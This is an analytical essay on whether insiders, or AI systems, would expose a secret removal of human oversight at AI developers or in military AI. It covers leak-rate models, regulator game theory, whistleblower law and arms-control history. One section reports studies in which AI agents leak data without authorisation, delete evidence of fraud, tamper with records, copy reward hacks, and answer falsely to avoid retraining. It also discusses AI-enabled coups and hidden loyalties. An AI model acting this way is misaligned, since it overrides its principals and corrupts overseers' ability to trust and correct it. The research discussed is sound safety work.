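### Do large secrets always leak?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate how quickly conspiracies leak, in order to show that theories such as a faked Moon landing are implausible. He used three exposed cases:

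| Case | People Grimes counted | Years before exposure | Estimated chance of a leak, per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

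Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated the lowest leak rate consistent with that. He then applied the smallest of the three rates to other alleged conspiracies. He found that a secret could involve at most about 2,500 people for five years, or 125 for a century, if the risk of exposure was to stay below 5%.

Grimes's figures imply that small groups are likely to keep their secrets, although people often cite his work as evidence that secrets come out. At his lowest rate, twelve people would have about a one-in-20,000 chance of a leak each year. Even at his highest rate, the chance would be about 0.3%, and a silent year would leave the regulator's 20% almost unchanged. Ross calculates in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that a hundred conspirators would take about 7,327 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure.

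However, Grimes's rates are unreliable, with errors in both directions. All three secrets came out, so they may have been more likely to leak than secrets that are still hidden, which would make the rates too high. Grimes acknowledges this possible bias but expects his cautious choices elsewhere to outweigh it. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) adds that the Tuskegee study deceived its subjects for 40 years, while Grimes counted only the 25 after penicillin had become an effective treatment. Using all 40 would cut that case's rate to about 2.6 in a million.

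By contrast, counting whole institutions lowers the estimated leak rate. Hagen objects that most of the National Security Agency's 30,000 employees were probably never in a position to expose the programme. Grimes deliberately chose high headcounts to get a low rate. He mentions that 28 FBI agents were directly involved in the discredited hair analysis. With 28 people instead of 500, his method gives a leak rate of 0.44% per person per year, eighteen times higher. At that rate, a group of twelve would have a 5% chance of a leak each year, and a year without one would lower the regulator's estimate from 20% to 19%.

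Grimes also treats any leak as enough to end a conspiracy. As a counterexample, Hagen points to a technician at the phone company AT&T who said in 2006 that the company was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data. Two of the agency's employees also tried to raise the alarm. The surveillance became an acknowledged fact only after Edward Snowden, a contractor, released documents in 2013. Someone estimating q should therefore count only reports that come with enough evidence to be believed.

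Ross's objection to the assumption of independence is the most serious for human oversight. Senior conspirators can threaten junior ones, and someone who kept quiet last year is likely to keep quiet this year. Grimes's follow-up, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, still treats leaks as "memoryless", meaning a group that has kept a secret for ten years is as likely to leak next year as one that has just formed.

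Grimes's equation also caps expected leaks at one a year, so even a conspiracy of millions would take three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. A correction by Grimes (2016) fixed the equation for groups whose size changes, but kept this cap. The cap makes almost no difference for small groups.

Even so, the silence of insiders does not prove that nobody has secretly removed human oversight. Large state programmes involving thousands of people have stayed secret for years, and there is no good estimate of how likely a dozen colleagues at an AI company would be to leak.

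### Why a regulator should sometimes investigate without a tip

A regulator's own habits can keep insiders quiet. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, model this as a game among a regulator, a boss who may break the rules and an insider who knows whether he has. The *Review of Economic Studies* published a later version as *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). The game runs as follows:

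1. The regulator commits to two probabilities, one of investigating after a complaint and one of investigating without a complaint.
2. The boss decides whether to break the rules. He also threatens to punish the insider if an investigation takes place.
3. The insider decides whether to complain. The boss never sees her message, but he sees whether investigators arrive.

If the regulator investigates only after complaints, an investigation proves to the boss that the insider complained. Formal anonymity doesn't help, since only one person could have complained. The boss can then threaten terrible retaliation without ever having to carry it out, because the threat keeps the insider quiet. The regulator sees no complaints, and the boss goes on breaking the rules.

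Investigating some companies without a complaint weakens a boss's threat to punish insiders who speak up. Silence protects an insider less, because she may be punished anyway. The boss must also sometimes carry out an expensive punishment against someone who kept quiet as he wanted.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel illustrate the model with a boss who gains 5 units by breaking the rules and loses 10 if the regulator investigates him. With their other example values, the best policy is to investigate half of the companies that attract a complaint and about 5% of those that don't. A regulator that could not defend ignoring half of its complaints could instead investigate all of them and about 10% of the other companies.

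In the model, more witnesses do not help if the regulator investigates only after a complaint, because the boss can threaten all of them at once and silence everyone. This is an extreme form of shared fear, and real bosses have less control over a hundred people than the boss in the model does. But it shows how employees could all stay silent no matter how many of them knew.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel also prove that, under any single investigation policy, a given number of complaints is compatible with any amount of wrongdoing. A regulator can learn more by changing the policy. Suppose it investigates 20% of companies with complaints and 4% of those without, then doubles both rates. The ratio between them stays the same, so an investigation reveals as much about the insider as before. If the share of companies with complaints then falls from 10% to 6%, at least 4% of companies must have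 stopped breaking the rules.

The evidence from real regulators is thin. Until 2004, the British panel that checks companies' accounts investigated only after complaints and received about four a year. It then began reviewing 180 to 270 companies a year on its own initiative, and complaints rose to about 50 a year. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this only a suggestive anecdote, partly because accounting standards were changing across Europe at the same time.

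An experiment at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer gives stronger support to the idea that people speak more freely when their answers can't incriminate them. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed workers by phone about harassment. They asked all 2,245 participants about their direct supervisor, according to VoxDev, a site on development economics. For a randomly chosen group, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint didn't prove that the worker had made one.

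Researchers can subtract the automatic complaints. If the survey turns 20% of answers into complaints and 25% of the final answers are complaints, the true rate is 5 ÷ 80, or about 6%. Reporting of physical harassment rose by 290% from 1.5% under direct questioning, of sexual harassment by 271% from 1.8%, and of threatening behaviour by 45% from 9.9%. Direct questions had therefore missed about three quarters of the physical harassment that workers would report with this protection. Workers may be more willing to report harassment, which happens to them, than a broken promise to outsiders.

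A regulator could use the same method to ask the developer's twenty reviewing engineers whether they have time to read what they approve. If nobody would complain, the survey would still record about four complaints. If half would, it would record about twelve, a clear sign that approval is nominal, so the method can reveal a common experience. But it can't reveal a secret that very few people know. If only one engineer knew of a problem, the expected number would rise from 4 to 4.8, too small a change to distinguish from chance.

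### False and mistaken reports

The chance of a false alarm greatly affects how much a report proves but has little effect on how much silence proves. If twelve people know the secret and the chance of a false alarm is 1%, a convincing report raises the regulator's estimate of the probability that oversight has been secretly removed from 20% to 88%. If the chance of a false alarm is 10%, the same report raises the estimate only to 43%, while a year without reports would still lower it from 20% to about 16%.

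A report of a partial removal deserves more checking, because fewer people know enough to make a true report. If only three people would know about the removal, a report raises the estimated probability that it happened to 69%, even with a 1% false-alarm rate.

Many false reports would be honest mistakes. A reviewing engineer who finds approvals she doesn't remember giving may have forgotten them, or may not know that the company has publicly changed its policy. Malicious reports are harder to deal with. Chassang and Padró i Miquel warn that protecting insiders with random investigations can also protect someone who wants to harm an honest employer.

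But a grudge is a poor reason to dismiss a report. Beri and Baker found signs of a grudge in at least a third of the 30 successful whistleblowers they studied. They argue that the number of false tips matters less than the chance that one succeeds, because a company that expects punishment whether or not it obeys the rules has less reason to obey them.

### A small chance of exposure can still deter

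Detection means finding out that a company has removed oversight. Deterrence means persuading it not to. A regulator can be poor at the first and still achieve the second, because a company that cares only about money will keep its promise if

chance of punishment × penalty > gain from breaking the promise

Suppose the developer saves $10 million a year by letting the model approve changes. With twelve people in the secret and a 31% chance of exposure, a penalty above about $33 million would make removing human approval unprofitable on average. The regulator would still miss more than two thirds of such removals in any one year. So the estimate that at most a third of corporate frauds come to light does not, on its own, show that deterrence fails.

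Exposure deters a developer only if the consequences are serious enough. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for a single violation would not deter the developer even if exposure were certain. The prospect of losing customers, or of rivals abandoning their own promises, might.

A partial removal is harder to detect but saves less money. If the model approved only 70 changes a week, the developer might save $1 million a year and need to tell only three people. The chance of exposure would fall to 9%, but a penalty of about $11 million would be enough to deter the developer. A fine reduced in proportion to the number of unreviewed changes would be too small, since a tenth of $33 million is only $3.3 million.

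False reports weaken deterrence because they can get honest developers penalized too. If an honest developer had a 10% chance of suffering the same penalty, breaking the promise would add only 21 percentage points to that risk, and the penalty would have to rise from $33 million to about $49 million to remain as strong a deterrent.

Deterrence also affects how much silence proves. If heavy penalties had already persuaded most developers to keep their promises, the regulator might start from a 5% probability of removal, and a silent year with twelve potential informants would lower it to about 4%. The regulator's confidence would then come mostly from the penalty rather than the silence. It would also depend on how likely executives think they are to be exposed, and those who trust their twelve colleagues completely may put that chance near zero.

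Very large penalties give the boss more reason to silence people, so the regulator has to hide the insider's role much more carefully. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's example, raising the boss's loss from 10 units to 100 means that the regulator needs to investigate only 5% of companies with complaints, but it must also investigate about 2% of those without. A complaint then makes an investigation only about twice as likely, compared with almost ten times as likely with the smaller loss.

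*Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) finds that severe punishment can make reports almost worthless as evidence. In its model, an offender may harm several people, each of whom knows only about her own case. When the punishment is very large, an offender who has committed one offence is more reluctant to commit another. A victim can therefore infer that others probably have nothing to report, and she is less willing to accuse him if she expects to be the only accuser. Offences remain common, and one remedy is to reduce the punishment. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) finds a similar problem when a court combines several accusations to decide whether someone committed at least one offence.

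This result doesn't apply directly to the twelve people at the developer, who all know the same secret. It is more relevant to reviewing engineers who each find a few approvals they never gave. An engineer who thinks she is the only one affected may expect nobody to support her, so a regulator would help more by asking all twenty engineers about their approvals than by only raising the fine.

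## Does automation leave fewer people who could report?

Automation usually leaves fewer people who could report, because the reviewers an AI system replaces are the people who would notice that review had stopped. Those who remain tend to be senior, well paid and involved in the decision. Dismissed reviewers can still talk, but their knowledge goes out of date. AI systems have access to a great deal of information. In some tests they reported wrongdoing to the authorities unprompted, but in others they deleted the evidence.

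At the imagined AI developer, twelve people know that a model approves 700 of the 1,000 weekly code changes under engineers' names. Four of them maintain the approval software and three tuned the reviewing model, and coding agents could take over both jobs. That would leave two managers, one member of the compliance staff and two executives. If each still had a 3% chance of making an effective report within a year, the chance of at least one such report would fall from 31% to 14%. For these five, 3% is probably too high, since they approved the arrangement or went along with it and would have to explain why.

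The twenty reviewing engineers don't know that oversight has been secretly removed, but any of them could deny giving an approval recorded in her name. Suppose the developer keeps only six of them to read the 300 changes that people still review. The software then has to record approvals for all 1,000 changes under six names, so each engineer appears to approve about 167 a week but remembers approving only 50. The cuts leave fewer potential witnesses, but each one has many more false approvals to notice.

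### When a secret no longer needs helpers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make a broader version of this argument about small groups seizing power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wanted to take over a country illegally has needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the state running. Those people could refuse or raise the alarm, so leaders had to avoid asking for too much. AI systems that can do the same work would remove that limit if they were loyal to the leader, whether openly or because somebody had secretly built them to be. The paper recommends rules against AI systems assisting coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to the most powerful systems among several parties.

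Dropping code review is a much smaller offence than a coup, but it too becomes easier to hide when it needs fewer helpers. The two are also connected, because someone who wanted to give a model a hidden loyalty might do it through an unreviewed change to training code.

The argument may overrate how much human helpers restrained their bosses. Cigna's doctors, for example, signed denials in batches for more than a decade. But some of them eventually described the system to reporters. If software had signed the denials by itself, reporters would have had no former doctors to interview.

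### Reviewers who have lost the work

A dismissed reviewer no longer has a job at the company to lose by reporting. Many people also witness the change from human reviewers to a model, because someone has to plan it, compare the model's decisions with the reviewers', and tell the reviewers what will happen to them. Meta's plan to automate its risk reviews reached the press about two months after an executive announced it to staff.

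The strength of a former reviewer's evidence depends on how many others left. If the developer dismisses all twenty engineers who review changes and keeps promising that engineers review every change, each of them has good reason to think the promise is false. If it dismisses only five, they can't tell whether the other fifteen took over their work. A company can also end review by not replacing people who leave, so nobody ever receives notice that review is ending. Former employees may still have shares or a reputation to protect, as OpenAI's old exit agreements showed.

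Auditors should therefore talk to reviewers during the changeover and when reviewers leave, before their knowledge becomes outdated. Auditors could also compare the number of reviewers with the number of approvals. A company can generate false approvals automatically, but the number of reviewers it reports has to match its payroll.

### Do AI systems report wrongdoing?

The reviewing model handles all 700 changes, far more than any engineer sees, so it might seem well placed to report wrongdoing. The debate about whether such systems would do so began with Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), a document describing the model's safety tests. When testers showed Opus 4 flagrant wrongdoing by its users, let it run commands on a computer, and gave it instructions such as "take initiative", it frequently locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and the police. The Decoder's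 *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* describes one test in which the model found manipulated clinical trial data at a fictional drug company and alerted the US drug regulator, the SEC and a newsroom.

Other companies' models did the same. The developer Theo Browne built SnitchBench, a test that gives models evidence of wrongdoing and tools for contacting outsiders. Willison (2025) recreated the test in *How often do LLMs snitch?* and concluded that the behaviour was less peculiar to Claude than people had assumed. In July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 contacted the government in 100% of runs and the media in 80%, according to Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds*, while Grok 3 mini was among the models least likely to report.

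*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal et al., 2025) examines what leads models to report wrongdoing. It counts as whistleblowing any attempt to send information beyond the conversation without the user's approval, even to the company's own compliance team. Rates varied widely between model families. Instructions to act morally raised them, while more complicated tasks and more obvious alternatives to whistleblowing lowered them. A model that reviews code, with a narrow task and no moral prompting, is therefore less likely to blow the whistle.

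*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 more recent models as agents at a simulated AI company that was about to publish an exaggerated safety result. The agent could raise the matter with colleagues and executives, who told it to drop the subject. It sent confidential information outside the company without permission in only 9 of 260 runs (20 per model), and no model did so more than three times.

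That count leaves out agents that worked through a person. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 found its outgoing email blocked and turned to a frightened junior researcher. It gave her evidence, told her that she didn't have to act, and helped her word an innocent-looking question, which she posted in a channel that other AI companies read.

We can't predict from these rates what a model would do in a real company. Lynch and colleagues searched for striking failures, and some models may have recognised that they were being tested. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, objects in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *This is AI out of control* (2026) that researchers can set up such scenarios to get a particular outcome. The fall from Grok 4's 100% to about 3% may also be due more to different instructions than to any change in the models.

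### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models not to report wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, prohibits "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality (e.g., whistleblowing, vigilantism)". A model that finds wrongdoing should refuse to help with it.

Anthropic's position is less absolute. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) accept that a model could in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders once it has exhausted other options. For now they want Claude to rule out doing so without authorisation, because its judgment isn't good enough, mistakes could be serious, and society has no arrangements for handling reports from AI models. Claude may still raise concerns or openly decline to continue. Google had published no comparable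 document for its Gemini models when Lynch and colleagues wrote.

A reviewing model that followed either policy would raise its concern with the people who deployed it, who already know about the problem. It could refuse to approve changes, which would at least force them to find another model. But it might not have a concern to raise, because the approval software adds the engineers' names afterwards and the model does not have to see them.

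### Mistakes, and owners who can rewrite the witness

Anthropic warned in 2025 that Opus 4 could make misguided reports if users gave it incomplete or misleading information. In later tests with Anthropic's *Petri*, a tool that uses one AI system to probe another in simulated scenarios, models sometimes tried to report conduct that was explicitly harmless, such as a company putting sugar in candy. They seemed to react more to the scenario's resemblance to a whistleblowing story than to any harm.

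Even a low error rate would produce many false reports over enough tasks. A model that performed a million tasks a day and wrongly reported one in 100,000 would send 3,650 false reports a year. That is about a third of the roughly 11,000 tips that the SEC received in fiscal 2024 from everyone except its two most frequent senders.

A company can also control an AI system that could report wrongdoing in ways it can't control an employee. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's producer can monitor and modify both its behaviour and its internal workings. The producer could retrain a model that objects, and a company that only uses the model could cut off its email or switch to another one. Whistleblower laws protect people from retaliation, so they don't cover any of these actions. The paper asks whether the EU's Whistleblower Directive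 would protect an engineer who sets up an automated system to make reports. That question is more practical, because the company could fire the engineer.

### Agents that go along

Many AI agents help hide wrongdoing when the boss asks. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested 16 models as agents monitoring messages at a fictional bank. An employee finds evidence of fraud, meets the chief executive in the basement and then writes that he is trapped and bleeding. The chief executive tells the agent to delete the employee's messages. Agents deleted evidence in 105 of 160 runs and tried to get help in only 16 runs, ten of them with GPT-5.2. The test measures obedience under strong pressure, because the instructions told agents to obey the chief executive and protect profits. However, a company with a secret could write similar instructions.

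In another scenario by Lynch and colleagues, a founder closing his company wanted to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. AI agents tampered with company records in 119 of 260 runs. Some models never did, while DeepSeek V4 did in every one of its runs. An executive who wanted help hiding something could try several models and keep the most compliant one.

Wrongdoing can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the test. Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, about a third of the agents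 who saw those cheats still cheated.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. But when the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. This is discouraging in the developer's case, because a coding agent that took over the approval software would find the false signatures already working and accepted. However, copying a cheat is different from failing to report one, and models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat.

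Agents in teams may also overlook problems that none of them caused. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system, and when they found harm they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. On a second task, recommending news articles, the gap for the same model was only 3 points.

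Requiring the coders to take safety concerns to the manager did not close the gap on the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and free to change any part of it. A developer that replaced its engineers with agents could make one of them responsible for checking that people still review what the company promised they would. If nobody has that job, a thousand copies of a model may be no better than one at noticing a breach, because they are likely to overlook the same ones.

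An AI system may make a false report to protect behaviour it favours. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether Claude had followed an instruction that it had refused on ethical grounds. When told that an honest answer would train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview answered falsely in 86% of cases. The rate fell to 17% when the researchers reversed the stated consequence. They had chosen refusals that Claude models would probably favour, and other companies' models gave far fewer false answers.

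### Inside the company, or outside it?

Aengus Lynch, who led the 2026 tests, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the agent that coached the junior researcher was "clearly an example of AI out of control", even if its motives were ethical. Nobody had told the agent to leak, and it supplied much of what persuaded the researcher, so it is hard to say who was responsible. This is the best argument for letting models report only to people inside the organisation. If a model may send out secrets whenever it judges the cause good enough, its owner has no protection when that judgment is wrong. Companies would also have reason to keep such a model away from the records that might reveal wrongdoing.

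Internal reports work well when managers don't know about a problem and would want to fix it, but managers who secretly remove oversight already know and don't want it fixed. Slavkovik and colleagues propose that an agent's reports about its own producer go first to internal compliance, then to an independent auditor, and then to a regulator. An agent could go higher if the first step failed, or skip it in an emergency. Investigators would screen each claim against reliable evidence and replace the reporter's identity with a pseudonym. A pseudonym would do little to hide the identity of the developer's only reviewing model, but the screening would catch some mistakes.

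An outside channel is easier to defend if the law or an audit contract authorises it in advance and limits it to facts. The reviewing model could send an auditor a weekly list of every change it approved. The auditor would receive 700 entries, compare them with a log that credits engineers with all 1,000 approvals, and know which engineers to question. Slavkovik and colleagues concede that their proposal is closer to auditing than to whistleblowing, which is an advantage here because the model doesn't have to judge whether anyone has done wrong and leaks nothing.

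The developer could still defeat the channel by running a second reviewing model that sends no list. But someone would have to set up that model and pay for its computing power, and for now that would probably be a person who could report it.

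## Can insiders expose a government's secret breach?

Insiders have exposed secret weapons programmes, but some of the best-known informants had to leave their countries to do it, and outsiders still needed other evidence to confirm what they said. If a government promised a rival that people would stay in charge of its military AI, and then secretly let the AI decide, it would leave less evidence than a weapons factory does. Anyone on its staff who told the rival could go to prison as a spy.

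### What the proposals ask of insiders

Baker and colleagues propose six ways for countries to check that others are following an AI agreement. Three are technical, such as sensors attached to AI chips. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. A whistleblower reveals a breach on purpose, but staff in interviews may reveal one by accident, because those who have agreed on a lie must all tell it convincingly and keep their stories consistent.

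Because a government might watch its staff closely enough to catch someone sending even an encrypted message, Baker and colleagues suggest that each country regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building secured by the other side's inspectors. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the employer couldn't tell who had talked. Inspectors would ask only questions that both sides had agreed on, which would limit how many legitimate secrets an employee could give away.

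Baker and colleagues also list who would know about each type of violation:

| Violation | People likely to know |
|---|---|
| False declarations about known AI work | Researchers and engineers on the project, officials who order or coordinate the violation, specialists who defeat the technical checks |
| Undeclared work in a known data centre | The same groups, plus the data centre's managers |
| Work in a hidden data centre | All of these, plus builders, suppliers, maintenance and security staff, and people in finance, procurement and law |

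Secretly removing human oversight is most like the first type, which has the fewest witnesses, because a country can stop reviewing decisions without building or buying anything. Baker and colleagues point out that large AI projects involve hundreds of people. Google's first Gemini model, for example, had 1,254 listed contributors. But most people who help build a model would never learn whether an army officer still checks what it recommends.

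Baker and colleagues are unsure whether rewards and anonymity would be enough if a determined state confined the secret to a few loyal, closely watched people.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate the feasibility of whistleblower programmes and interviews as "High" and estimate that countries could set them up in less than a year. The rating assumes political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their ratings. A "High" rating also means only that there is no major technical obstacle, so a programme that is easy to set up might still receive no reports.

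One good argument for relying on insiders is that they can check loosely defined safety commitments, while many technical methods can check only narrow claims about a model. This matters for human oversight because a sensor on a chip can't detect whether an officer read a recommendation before approving it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. Article X protects anyone, including contractors, suppliers and public officials, who in good faith gives the coalition credible information about a violation. It cancels confidentiality agreements that forbid such reports, and offers whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe travel. A country that mistreated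 a whistleblower would be breaking the treaty. According to Scher and colleagues, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection rules contain no such protection, so informants depend on their own country's laws.

A whistleblower's report still might not lead to an inspection. The draft treaty lets inspectors enter a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if its Executive Council agrees by consensus. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so either could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes inspections harder to block. If one country demands an inspection of another, it goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's own council vote to stop it, though no country has ever demanded such an inspection.

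Scher and colleagues admit the political will for their treaty does not exist yet. They also left out payments to whistleblowers, which could look like paying citizens to betray their countries. The treaty restricts AI development rather than military use, so someone who reported that officers had stopped reviewing an AI system's decisions would have to show that her government had falsified a declaration or created a serious risk of human extinction.

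*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) compares 28 ways to check that countries have stopped forbidden research and concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be best at finding covert projects. Signed statements from several employees that no forbidden research is under way would cost little but be useless against a highly competent cheat. Scher bases the ranking on an informal assessment and remains uncertain how easily countries could verify such limits. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a covert project would mainly need computing power, and there might be few researchers left to defect.

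Scher wrote or co-wrote three of these four papers, so their agreement about whistleblowers is weaker evidence than it seems. None of the four tests whether insiders would speak up, but the history of secret weapons programmes gives some idea.

### Three secrets that insiders revealed

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly behind an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, estimated that the programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak, twice the size of the largest group in Grimes's calculation of how fast secrets leak. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected a leak from the plant but couldn't prove it.

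Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in October 1989. He described a programme much larger than Western governments had imagined. Britain and the United States raised it privately with the Soviet leadership, and in January 1991 their experts visited four sites. Their hosts denied everything and kept some areas closed, but the visitors saw enough to believe Pasechnik. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed. Alibek defected the same year and confirmed much of Pasechnik's account.

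Even with a senior scientist's testimony, it took more than two years to get an admission. The convention had no inspectors, so the two governments had to negotiate their own visits. A government may also have good reasons not to use a tip about a rival. These two kept quiet in public partly to protect their relations with a reforming Soviet leader.

Alibek later said he had believed the United States had a similar programme until he toured American sites in late 1991. An insider who thinks the other side is cheating may see her own government's breach as self-defence. If so, letting staff see evidence that the rival is keeping its promise could encourage more reports than a reward would.

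Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona from the mid-1970s until 1985. The centre employed about 2,700 people, of whom roughly 150 could enter the underground building where Vanunu worked. American scientists had visited Dimona several times in the 1960s without finding evidence of a weapons programme. Vanunu took about 60 photographs inside and brought them to the *Sunday Times* in London. The newspaper had nuclear experts question him and study the pictures before it published his story in October 1986.

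By then Israeli agents had lured Vanunu to Rome, drugged him and shipped him to Israel. A court convicted him of treason and espionage, and he spent 18 years in prison, more than eleven of them in solitary confinement. Israel has still neither confirmed nor denied that it has nuclear weapons. It had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the secret Vanunu revealed was not a breach of that treaty, and no inspection followed.

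In Iraq, an insider's account directly helped inspectors. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors visited its declared nuclear material about twice a year without reporting a problem, while several thousand people worked on a secret weapons programme, some of them at the same site. In 1991, after the Gulf War, an Iraqi defector told American officials that the country had been enriching uranium with huge magnets, a method most experts considered obsolete.

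Intelligence analysts learned from the defector's account what to look for in aerial and satellite images. That June, inspectors went to a military base to find the equipment and photographed trucks carrying it away while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme within about ten days. The inspectors could get results this quickly because they had unusual powers. Iraq had just lost a war, and the UN Security Council had ordered it to let them in.

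A later Iraqi informant shows why such accounts need checking. An engineer code-named Curveball told German officials that Iraq had built mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used his story in February 2003 to justify invading Iraq. That month, UN inspectors visited the site he had described and found no sign of the laboratories, but the invasion went ahead in March. He later admitted making the story up.

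In all three true cases, outsiders could check the insider's account against physical things: fermentation tanks, an underground plant and magnets several metres across. An army that stopped reviewing an AI system's recommendations would keep the same computers and officers, and perhaps the same approval records. An insider might have to copy classified files to prove the breach, and other countries would have trouble telling whether the files were genuine.

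### Reporting a breach without becoming a spy

The laws that might protect an engineer at an AI company do little for someone in an army or intelligence agency. The EU's AI Act and Whistleblower Directive both exclude national security, and the main American law protecting federal whistleblowers does not cover the intelligence agencies.

American intelligence staff can instead use the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. It lets them report an "urgent concern" about classified work to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing within the government, and through that office to Congress's intelligence committees. An urgent concern can be a serious abuse, a violation of law or a false statement to Congress, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. Later rules forbid agencies to retaliate, but staff generally have to pursue retaliation complaints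 within the government rather than in court.

None of these channels leads to the press or to another country. The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to give a foreign government defence information with reason to believe that it will harm the United States or benefit the other country. The penalty can be life in prison or, in some cases, death. A report that helped China catch the United States breaking an agreement would almost certainly benefit China, even if the agreement made both countries safer.

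Chinese law also punishes people who pass state secrets abroad, with death in the gravest cases. At home, a Chinese officer has no independent courts, opposition party or free press to turn to. An agreement that relied on insiders would therefore probably expose American violations more often than Chinese ones, and silence from Chinese staff would be weaker evidence of compliance than silence from Americans. American negotiators might reasonably refuse to depend on whistleblowers alone.

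### An understanding that nobody has explained

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Press reports of the agreement rely on Bessent's account. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

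The two governments have been more explicit about other agreements. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Chinese state media published a numbered list of eight outcomes (reproduced in China Military, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). But AI guardrails were politically awkward for Trump, who was publicly rejecting them that month while the two countries held their first AI dialogue (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

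Even Bessent's description contains two different standards. In a longer quotation in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that superintelligence makes, and then that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first standard would cover a single drone strike, but the second might not. Neither defines involvement, which could mean as little as the twenty seconds an Israeli officer spent on each target that Lavender suggested.

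Suppose an American intelligence analyst discovers that an AI system chooses 1,000 targets a week. Officers examine 300, and the system approves the other 700 itself under officers' names. Her superiors could answer that no single strike is a "major" action, and that a human was involved because a general switched the system on. They could add that the understanding with China is a matter of policy, which can't be the subject of an urgent concern.

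Her report would be much stronger if the Pentagon had told Congress that an officer examines every target. She could then report that the Pentagon had made a false statement to Congress, with the 700 false names as evidence. But this would protect only the promise made to Congress and not the one made to China, because the inspector general and the committees would have no duty to tell China what they found.

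An agreement with precise written terms could give an insider a breach to report. It could say, for example, that a named officer must examine the evidence for every strike on people, have the authority to refuse, and record the reasons for any approval. It would need separate rules for missile defences that have to fire within seconds. Each country could also make breaches a crime under its own law, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to do for violations of its ban. An American who reported a breach to an inspector general would then be reporting a crime rather than a disagreement about policy.

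The agreement could also authorise interviews like those Baker and colleagues propose. An officer who answered an agreed question from a Chinese inspector would be carrying out her government's treaty obligations, so she shouldn't risk prosecution as a spy. The inspector might ask only how many targets she had examined the previous month, and compare her answer with the number of approvals under her name. Neither number would reveal what the targets were, but armies might still refuse because the totals would show how intensively they were fighting.
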